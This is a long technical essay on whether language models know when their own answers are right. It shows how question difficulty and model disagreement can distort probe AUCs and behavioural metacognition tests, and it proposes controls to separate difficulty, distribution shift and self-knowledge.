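Selecting contested questions changes both the mix of difficulty levels and the link between difficulty and M's success. Medium questions make up 48% of the contested questions but only 20% of the full set. M is right on 95% of all easy questions and 10% of all hard ones, but among contested questions it is right on 50% of each.

To separate the two effects, suppose someone matched the contested sample's mix of difficulty by drawing 38 easy, 100 medium and 72 hard questions at random, without looking at the models' answers. On average, M would be right on 36.1 of the easy questions, 50 of the medium ones and 7.2 of the hard ones, and difficulty would predict its success with an AUC of about 0.82.

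The change in the mix therefore lowers the AUC from 0.91 to 0.82. Choosing questions by their outcomes then lowers it to 0.50, which accounts for more than three quarters of the total drop.

In the disagreement subset, M is right whenever N is wrong. A distribution shift in the usual sense doesn't create this dependence. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, blurred photographs without first checking which ones the networks classified correctly. Blurring may make a frog harder to recognise, but one network's failure doesn't guarantee another's success.

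The difference matters for the rival explanation that contested questions are unlike the probes' training questions. Ashuach and colleagues trained each probe on nine tenths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every question had been tested. About one in five of the factual training questions was therefore contested. The contested test questions come from the same source and resemble the inputs the probes were trained on. They could still be unfamiliar to the language models, but the drop in AUC doesn't show that they are.

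### When difficulty cancels and when it returns

M and N are equally accurate in the example, but real models differ in accuracy. Under the Rasch model, a contested question's difficulty doesn't help predict which of two models is right, even if one is much better.

In that model, the odds of a right answer are $e^{\theta-b}$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ the item's difficulty. If the models' errors are independent at each level of difficulty, then

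$$\frac{P(\text{only M right})}{P(\text{only N right})} = \frac{e^{\theta_M-b}}{e^{\theta_N-b}} = e^{\theta_M-\theta_N}.$$

The difficulty $b$ has disappeared. The next table shows this for model M, with ability 1, and model N, with ability 0.

| Difficulty | M right | N right | Exactly one right | M's share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 16% | 73% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
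| 3 | 12% | 5% | 16% | 73% |

M wins 73% of the contested questions at every difficulty level, so knowing the level doesn't help predict which ones it wins. The AUC of difficulty is again 0.5, because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall.

This cancellation is the purpose of the Rasch model. Rasch argued in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961) that a comparison between two people should not depend on which test items they answered. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* derives the formula from that requirement. *The Disappearing Beta Trick* (2014) covers the reverse case, in which one person answers two items and gets exactly one right. The person's ability then cancels, leaving only the items' relative difficulty. If the person gets both right or both wrong, the items are too easy or too hard for that person, but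 the answers don't show which item is harder.

Only the contested items give information about which of two models is better, but the same algebra implies that those items can't show whether a probe can detect difficulty.

The cancellation fails if one model's accuracy falls faster than the other's as questions become harder. Educational testing has a parameter for this steepness, called discrimination. In *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009), it belongs to the item and multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, and the Rasch model is the special case in which it is 1 for every item. Giving each language model its own slope, $a_M$ or $a_N$, makes the log-odds that M is the one that is right

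$$\log\frac{P(\text{only M right})}{P(\text{only N right})} = (a_M\theta_M - a_N\theta_N) - (a_M-a_N)\,b.$$

Whichever of M and N has the steeper slope tends to win the easier contested questions and lose the harder ones.

Suppose M is still right on 95% of the easy questions, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, but N is right on 85%, 50% and 20%. Each model is still right on 52% of all questions. The results on the contested questions are now as follows.

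| Questions | Only M right | Only N right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57 | 17 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | 32 | 72 |

A probe that detects only difficulty, and gives easier questions higher scores, has an AUC of 0.70 for M's correctness on these questions and 0.30 for N's. The two AUCs must add up to 1 because exactly one of the models is right on each contested question, so an AUC well below 0.5 doesn't mean the probe is broken. On all 1,000 questions, the same scores predict N's correctness with an AUC of 0.81.

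Guessing has a similar effect when the models differ in ability. The three-parameter model also includes a minimum chance of success, for example 0.25 on questions with four options. With that minimum and the same abilities of 1 and 0 as above, M is right on 73% of the contested questions at a difficulty of −2, but only 56% at a difficulty of 3. On very hard questions both models are guessing, so M's greater ability makes little difference.

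Something like this seems to have happened on MATH. In the version of the test that includes Qwen-3-32B, the published leads and shares closed imply AUCs of about 0.66 for both of Gemma's probes on contested problems and about 0.38 for both of Llama's. (Rounding could move Llama's figures by about 0.04.)

Llama's self-probe therefore tended to give higher scores to the problems that Llama got wrong. Information about Llama's own chances of being right should raise a self-probe's AUC, so the low figure probably comes from features of the problems that affect all the models. Unequal slopes would explain it if Llama's accuracy falls more slowly with difficulty than the accuracy of the models it disagrees with. Checking this would require accuracy by difficulty, which Ashuach and colleagues do not report.

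### The other model's signal changes sign

So far, the probes have detected only features of the question. An external probe may also use a shortcut by detecting whether N itself will succeed. Across the original example's 1,000 questions, M is right on 80% of those N gets right (415 of 520) and 22% of those N gets wrong (105 of 480). A probe trained to predict M's correctness from N's activations can therefore learn that N's success predicts M's.

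On contested questions, M is always wrong when N is right. The probe learned from the full set that N's success predicts M's success, so the more it relies on N's success, the lower its AUC on contested questions.

In this example, M's activations contain no model-specific signal. Both probes can tell hard questions from the rest, but neither can tell easy questions from medium ones. The external probe also predicts whether N will be right.

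| Probe for M's correctness | What it detects | AUC on all questions | AUC on contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probe | whether the question is hard | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| External probe | whether the question is hard and whether N will be right | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The external probe does slightly better on the full set because N's success helps separate the easy questions from the medium ones. When a question isn't hard, M is right 86% of the time if N is right and 58% of the time if N is wrong. On the contested questions, N's success is misleading because M is wrong whenever N is right. The self-probe leads by 0.22 there, even though it detects nothing about M beyond the question's difficulty.

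Ashuach and colleagues found the same pattern on factual questions, although their gaps are far smaller.

The reversal occurs only if the external probe detects difficulty imperfectly. If it could tell all three levels apart, N's success would give it no further information about M, because the two models' errors are independent at each level. Training would then give N's success no weight, and both probes would score 0.5 on the contested questions. Real probes are unlikely to detect difficulty that well.

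A small effect is enough to match the published gaps. Suppose an external probe ranks contested questions by a yes-or-no signal that matches N's correctness on 52% of them, where guessing would match on 50%. The probe's AUC for predicting M's correctness would be 0.48. A self-probe with an AUC of 0.50 would then lead by 0.02, about as much as in many of the published results.

On the web page for their study, Ashuach and colleagues describe the use of disagreement subsets as "eliminating the external proxy". The selection does remove the advantage that an external probe gets from N's success, but N's success remains just as informative, in the opposite direction. The researchers trained the probes on the full set, which stops them from learning the reversed rule, but the rule they learn instead fails systematically on the contested questions.

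If difficulty cancels, one can divide the self-probe's lead into two parts:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{external}} = (\text{AUC}_{\text{self}}-0.5) + (0.5-\text{AUC}_{\text{external}}).$$

The term $\text{AUC}_{\text{self}}-0.5$ is evidence of a signal specific to the target, M, and $0.5-\text{AUC}_{\text{external}}$ is evidence of a signal specific to N. In the example above, the whole lead of 0.22 comes from N.

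The reversal therefore doesn't support the claim that no language model has information about its own correctness. If difficulty cancels, an external probe's AUC can fall below 0.5 only if N's activations contain information about N's success beyond the question's difficulty. In the example, the external probe has an AUC of 0.28 for M's correctness on the contested questions, so the same scores have an AUC of 0.72 for N's correctness.

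A signal in one model can also make both models' self-probes appear to succeed. When N is the target, its self-probe scores higher than the probe on M's activations because it detects N's success. When M is the target, its self-probe scores higher because the probe on N's activations falls below 0.5. Both results come from N's signal, so they are not separate evidence about the two models.

Ashuach and colleagues report that self-probes outperformed external probes for every pair of their three main models on all three factual datasets. If neither model in a pair had a signal of its own, and difficulty cancelled, both probes would score 0.5 and neither would lead. At least one model in each pair must therefore have such a signal, so at least two of the three models do. The leads alone do not show whether all three have one or, if only two do, which two.

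### Testing the argument against distribution shift

Ashuach and colleagues (Appendix E.3) reject distribution shift as the explanation because it should hurt all probes equally, but the external probes were hurt more.

But the self-probes lost nearly as much. The next table gives AUCs for TriviaQA, averaged over layers and calculated from the published leads and shares closed. The published figures are rounded, so the AUCs could be off by about 0.02.

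| Target | External probe, all questions | Self-probe, all questions | External probe, contested | Self-probe, contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

(Llama's two probes were practically tied on the full set, so the same calculation is impossible there. On contested questions, its external probe scored about 0.49 and its self-probe about 0.50.)

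Every probe in the table lost between about 0.17 and 0.26. The external probes lost more than the self-probes, but only by 0.016 for Gemma, 0.025 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.032 for Qwen-3-32B, so each self-probe lost about nine tenths as much as its external counterpart. Most of the drop is to be expected from choosing questions on which difficulty no longer predicts success.

If the selection had lowered both AUCs by the same amount, the leads on contested questions would equal those on the full set, but for most targets they differ. Llama's lead on HotpotQA, for example, went from −0.012 on the full set to 0.020 on contested questions. The argument in the appendix therefore rules out an equal loss across all probes as the explanation for these changes, whether that loss comes from harder questions, noisier labels or the cancellation of difficulty.

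Gemma is a partial exception because its lead was only slightly larger on the contested questions than on the full set, rising from 0.021 to 0.025 on HotpotQA and from 0.017 to 0.023 on Mintaka. This leaves little extra loss by the external probes to explain.

But the external probes' larger loss does not show that the signal is in the target's activations. The reversal would also produce a larger loss, because it lowers only the external probes' AUC. The appendix considers only two other explanations: the target's self-knowledge and a shift that affects every probe equally.

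The absolute AUCs suggest that the reversal may account for some of the leads. Ashuach and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA, but its self-probe ranked contested questions no better than guessing and led only because the external probe did worse than guessing. Llama's lead on TriviaQA and Gemma's on HotpotQA are similar, with self-probes at about 0.50 and external probes at 0.49 and 0.48. Gemma's result on TriviaQA looks more like evidence about the target, because the external probe was at about 0.50 and the self-probe at 0.53.

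These interpretations assume that difficulty cancels out, but for Qwen-2.5-7B it apparently didn't. Its external probe had an AUC of 0.56 on contested TriviaQA questions. A signal about the other model's success would push that figure below 0.5, so the probe must have used some feature of the questions that still predicted which model was right. If such features can raise both probes' AUCs for one target, they can lower both for another. Qwen-3-32B's self-probe might therefore contain a real signal about the model's own success that raised its AUC from 0.46 to 0.49. An AUC of 0.5 is the right baseline only among questions of equal difficulty.

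Unequal slopes also allow a case in which neither model's activations contain a model-specific signal. In the earlier example, where M's accuracy falls faster with difficulty than N's, both models' activations might indicate only difficulty, M's perfectly and N's less clearly. Probes on N's activations would then score closer to 0.5. The figures for N's activations are illustrative.

| Target | Probe on M's activations | Probe on N's activations | Self-probe's lead |
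|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| N | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The self-probe leads for both targets. For N, it leads because it is worse at detecting difficulty, and difficulty is misleading on these questions. The models here differ only in how their accuracy changes with difficulty, which is not a form of self-knowledge.

This account requires the model whose accuracy falls faster with difficulty to also have the clearer activations. Gemma's activations were usually the best external source on the full factual sets, but we do not know whether its accuracy also falls fastest with difficulty. The account can also be checked, because if difficulty is the only signal, the two self-probes for a pair of models cannot both score above 0.5 on the same contested questions.

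The scores at the probes' best layers are stronger evidence of the target's own signal than the averages are. At those layers, the self-probes for all four targets scored roughly 0.53 to 0.61 on the contested factual questions, and the external probes roughly 0.48 to 0.60. If every lead came from the reversal, the self-probes should have stayed at about 0.50. Picking the best of several layers raises both sets of scores somewhat, but with about 2,000 contested questions, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, so chance alone is unlikely to lift so many self-probes above 0.5. Features of the questions might also raise the self-probes' scores, for example if Gemma is better on sport and Llama on opera, but the external probes were trained on the same records of success and could have learned those patterns too.

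## Behavioural tests and controls for difficulty

A probe can find information about correctness in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. Behavioural tests check whether the model uses it by offering a choice, such as answering a question or passing it to someone else, and measuring whether the model chooses to answer the questions it would get right. Researchers can run these tests on commercial models whose activations are not public. Difficulty confounds these tests too, because a model that avoids every question that looks hard will also avoid many of its own errors.

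### A game of answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use on animals to study metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. In the Delegate Game, a model and an invented teammate try to get as many right answers as they can between them. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate got right. The model then answers or delegates each of a different set of questions. It had already answered these in a baseline test, so Ackerman could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right.

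The questions came from GPQA, a dataset of hard science questions, and SimpleQA, a dataset of short factual ones. Each dataset had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, making four question sets.

The main result is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together once a third is held constant. If $C$ is baseline correctness, $A$ the decision to answer and $P$ a control variable, it is

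$$r_{CA\cdot P}=\frac{r_{CA}-r_{CP}\,r_{AP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CP}^2)(1-r_{AP}^2)}}.$$

Ackerman controlled for several factors at once, including the question's length, its topic and, for GPQA, human ratings of its difficulty. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for what the paper calls "objective difficulty", which was the model's estimate, in a separate prompt, of the percentage of college-educated people who would get the question right.

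Another prompt measured self-reported difficulty by asking the model how confident it was of getting the question right itself. Ackerman used these self-reports as a comparison rather than a control, which makes sense because controlling for them would have removed some of the self-knowledge that the game is meant to detect. In most cases, the self-reports followed surface cues of difficulty more closely than the game decisions did, and followed the model's own baseline uncertainty less closely.

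After the controls, many models still had a weak tendency to keep the questions they had got right. The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, and few models had a significant correlation on all four sets. Replacing correctness with the entropy of the model's baseline answer probabilities raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. Entropy is a fairer test of whether a model uses the signal it has, because the answer probabilities predicted correctness with AUCs of only 0.5 to 0.75.

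Cues of difficulty often predicted decisions to delegate at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Some of these cues were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

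A model can also do well in this game without assessing itself, because "delegate" is one option alongside the possible answers. If "delegate" always has a probability of 0.3, the model will choose an answer with a probability of 0.6 over it, but will delegate when four answers have 0.175 each. It then delegates when it is unsure only because no answer stands out. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which some of the models first decided whether to answer and gave the answer later. The effect was smaller, but most of these models still showed it.

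The weakest part of the design is the control for difficulty, which for most of the questions relies on the model's guess about people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared such guesses with the results of real students on four sets of exam questions. Across more than 20 models, the average rank correlation was only 0.28, and GPT-5's was 0.34. The difficulty of the questions for the models, which they estimated with the Rasch model, matched human difficulty even less well. (The models' difficulty ratings also predicted their own errors hardly better than chance.)

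A poor control leaves much of the effect of difficulty in place. Suppose difficulty for models correlates at −0.5 with both correctness and the decision to answer, and nothing else connects the two. Correctness and the decision to answer then correlate at 0.25. Controlling for a guess at difficulty that correlates at 0.5 with the true difficulty lowers this only to 0.20, while a guess that correlates at 0.9 would lower it to 0.06. Partial correlations of the size Ackerman found could therefore arise without self-knowledge, although the other controls make that less likely. A difficulty estimate based on other models' answers would be a stronger control.

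Ackerman's second test is harder to pass by judging difficulty. In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its baseline answer was wrong and has to choose a different one without seeing that answer. The model can't work out which answer to avoid just from knowing that the question is hard. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told that the first answer had been lost. For three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), the extra changes on both multiple-choice sets did not fit any of the other strategies Ackerman considered, such as choosing at random. But the game tests whether a model can anticipate its answer, not whether it knows that the answer is right.

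*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted when each of four models would decline to answer. Altering a model's activations to change its confidence also changed how often it declined, and the change in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. This is good evidence that models act on their confidence, but that confidence could still be mostly an estimate of how hard the question is.

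### Measures that correct for bias but not for difficulty

A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, therefore measured how much confidence reveals about individual answers. The study borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its measure of metacognitive efficiency is

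$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. For example, suppose a model is right half the time, so the uncertainty is one bit. If it is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers and 20% of its low-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each, 0.72 bits remain and the efficiency is 0.28.

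Four models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These are the corrected results from July 2026, at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUC of confidence, TriviaQA | Efficiency, TriviaQA | Efficiency, Natural Questions |
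|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

More accurate models did not have more informative confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the base Llama model's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma's by 17. (Cacioli writes that Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both datasets, but on Natural Questions Mistral's was.)

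*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may report low confidence on questions that look difficult, whether or not they know the answer. A model that did the same could seem to know its own limits without knowing anything about itself.

They asked each model a question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their measure is

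$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is how often the model says yes when its answer is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says yes when its answer is wrong. Rates of 80% and 50% give 0.84. On TriviaQA, $d'$ was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's yes or no matched its correctness on 91% of questions, which sounds impressive, but always saying yes would have matched on 93%.

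Both measures correct for a model being usually right or usually saying yes, but neither corrects for how difficult the questions are. In the invented test with 400 easy, 200 medium and 400 hard questions, a model that could detect only these levels would have an efficiency of 0.50. If it said yes to everything except the hard questions, its hit rate would be 92%, its false-alarm rate 25% and its $d'$ 2.1. These scores are higher than any in either study. Real datasets may have a narrower range of difficulty, but a high score on either measure is not enough to show self-knowledge.

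Park and colleagues also trained models to combine right answers with accurate yes-or-no reports. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, then moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that did this best. This raised $d'$ from 0.29 to 1.02 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Better judgments of difficulty could have contributed to the increase.

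For their strongest control, they trained a small Qwen model on half of the questions in FictionalQA, a dataset about events that never happened, and then gave it the self-knowledge training on TriviaQA. On FictionalQA, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The fame of a person or place can't explain this, because the model had seen none of them before it was trained on FictionalQA. But its accuracy was about 51%, which suggests that the questions it could answer were mostly the ones it had trained on. It could have said yes whenever it recognised a question, without checking whether it could recall the answer. That would still be a model-specific signal, since a model that hadn't been trained on FictionalQA would recognise none of the questions.

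### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2026 on newer models give mixed results. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) had 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decide whether to keep each answer and whether to bet on it. On questions at the edge of their knowledge, every model scored between 50% and 75%, and none reliably distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On six deliberately misleading questions, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, and they kept and bet on every one. None of these six questions could be in the disagreement subset for any two of those 17 models.

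In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of one narrow task, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12). For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 the correlation was negative, so on average they were more confident when they were wrong. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

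*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closer to separating knowledge from familiarity. Across all questions, models were more confident about famous subjects. Among obscure subjects, fame had no relation to confidence (a correlation of −0.005), but models were slightly more confident when they knew the particular fact (0.134, or about 2% of the variation in confidence). This link may not be specific to each model, because some facts about obscure subjects are probably easier for every model.

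In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a written record of their past results. To estimate whether a new answer is right, their method finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share the model got right. It averages this share with a revised confidence that the model states after reading some of the record. Another model's record usually worked nearly as well, as one would expect if much of the record reflects shared difficulty, but it failed where the models' errors differed. Each model's record therefore contains some information specific to that model. Anyone who has the record can use that information, so the result isn't evidence that models have access to their internal states.

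### Wrong answer keys and unstable answers

Some items may be contested because the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. One arithmetic question states that someone had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they had, but the answer in the key is 2. Other questions were ambiguous, contradicted themselves or lacked necessary information. In most of the benchmarks, such faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. About 5% of GSM8K questions were faulty, as were up to 30% of those in the reading comprehension sets, which include HotpotQA.

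If the answer key says 2 but the correct answer is 14, a question can be mislabelled in two ways. If M answers 14 and N answers 2, the question enters the disagreement subset with M marked wrong and N marked right. If both answer 14, it looks like a shared error. Vendrow and colleagues found such faults by inspecting every question that at least one of several models seemed to get wrong. They missed any faulty question on which all the models matched the key, so their counts are lower bounds.

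Scoring rules can also create false disagreements. In earlier versions of Cacioli's study, an automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It might have accepted "Ankara" from one model but rejected "The capital of Turkey is Ankara" from another. Correcting the scorer raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13 points, and Cacioli withdrew the claim that less accurate models had more informative confidence. In a later check, 18% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were actually right.

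Such errors matter more on the questions where the models disagree than on the full set. Suppose models M and N are each right on 70% of questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20%. If the scorer rejects a tenth of N's right answers and none of M's, the models appear to disagree on 25% of the questions. Both models were in fact right on almost a quarter of these (6 of the 25 points). Those questions are mostly easy and all count as wins for M, so difficulty would again help to predict which model is marked right. The rule that Ashuach and colleagues used, which looks for an accepted answer anywhere in the text, avoids the main fault in Cacioli's first scorer, but other faults are still possible.

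Models can also disagree because their answers change between samples. If two models are each right in 60% of their attempts at a question, exactly one of them will be right 48% of the time, and a second run will produce a different set of contested questions. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token, but small changes to the prompt can still alter an answer. When Ackerman's models chose to answer a question in the Delegate Game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their baseline answers.

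Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, describe a mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B solved. When they rephrased it in seven ways without changing its meaning, the model gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no usable answer twice. Six of their eight reference models had got the original problem wrong.

Bao and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty for a model by the share of other models that failed it. On two sets of mathematics problems, a model's inconsistency across rewordings correlated with this difficulty at 0.53 and 0.56. Among problems the model had solved, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55. An unstable answer therefore partly reflects difficulty that other models share. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that repeated samples often contain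 the same error, so a stable answer may still be wrong.

### A test that separates the explanations

Six controls together could mostly separate difficulty, distribution shift and self-knowledge, though no single one does. The first is to measure difficulty on models other than M and N. Difficulty measured only on M and N would be exactly one half for every item in their disagreement subset, so there would be no differences in difficulty to match on.

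The second is to compare contested and uncontested items of equal difficulty. The AUC should count only pairs of items of the same difficulty, so that a probe that detects only difficulty scores 0.5 on both groups. Splitting a performance drop into the parts due to hard items and unseen items would not work here, because that method uses error rates rather than AUCs. The table gives the predictions of each explanation on its own, but more than one may be true.

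| Step | If only difficulty matters | If shift matters | If M has self-knowledge | Published or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure difficulty on models outside the pair | M and N disagree most where about half of the outside models are right | They also disagree often on items that most outside models get right | No prediction about which items are contested | Bao and colleagues did this for confidence; proposed for probes |
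| Match contested and uncontested items on difficulty | M's self-probe scores 0.5 on both | It scores lower on contested items | It scores above 0.5, and about equally, on both | Proposed |
| Check the familiarity of the matched items | Both groups are equally familiar | Contested items are less familiar, and the self-probe's lead disappears on familiar ones | The lead remains on familiar items | *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* did this for stated confidence; proposed for matched items |
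| Report absolute AUCs with M and then N as the target | All are 0.5 at equal difficulty | They move towards 0.5 but not past it | The probe on M's activations scores above 0.5 for M and below 0.5 for N on contested items | Ashuach and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues tested both directions; proposed at equal difficulty |
| Sample each answer repeatedly | M's success rate follows the outside difficulty | M and N often give stable but opposite answers | M's self-probe predicts its success rate better than difficulty does | Kadavath and colleagues and Bao and colleagues sampled repeatedly; proposed for matched items |
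| Check the labels | There is still no lead at equal difficulty | The lead still depends on familiarity | The lead remains, and may grow slightly | Vendrow and colleagues checked benchmarks and Cacioli a scorer; proposed for contested items |

The familiarity check could use feature density or the popularity of the people and places in each question. Absolute AUCs are necessary because the sign reversal can give a self-probe a lead when only the other model has a signal.

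The matching requires many outside models. For an item that half of all models would get right, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.18 with eight outside models and 0.05 with 100. Errors in these estimates can look like a shift, because among items with the same estimated difficulty, those that both M and N got right tend to be a little easier than those that both got wrong. A probe that detects only difficulty would then score above 0.5 on uncontested items and about 0.5 on contested ones.

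The number of contested items is another limit. Dividing about 2,000 contested TriviaQA questions into four groups by familiarity gives an AUC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.026 in each group, which is larger than many of the leads Ashuach and colleagues reported. Pooling several pairs of models or asking more questions would help. GSM1K is too small for this analysis.

Even a clear pass would leave one question open. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, is that the task must require information not available from the input. They found that some well-known tests fail this condition. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. The six steps address this condition, and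 are stricter because they also compare M with other models.

The second condition requires the model to represent something about its own states, such as that it guessed an answer, and not merely to have those states. M's margin would not meet this condition, yet a self-probe that detects only the margin could pass all six steps. Adding M's own answer probabilities as a baseline would show whether the self-probe detects anything more. However, Singh and colleagues argue that showing a model meets the second condition also requires evidence about how it works inside.
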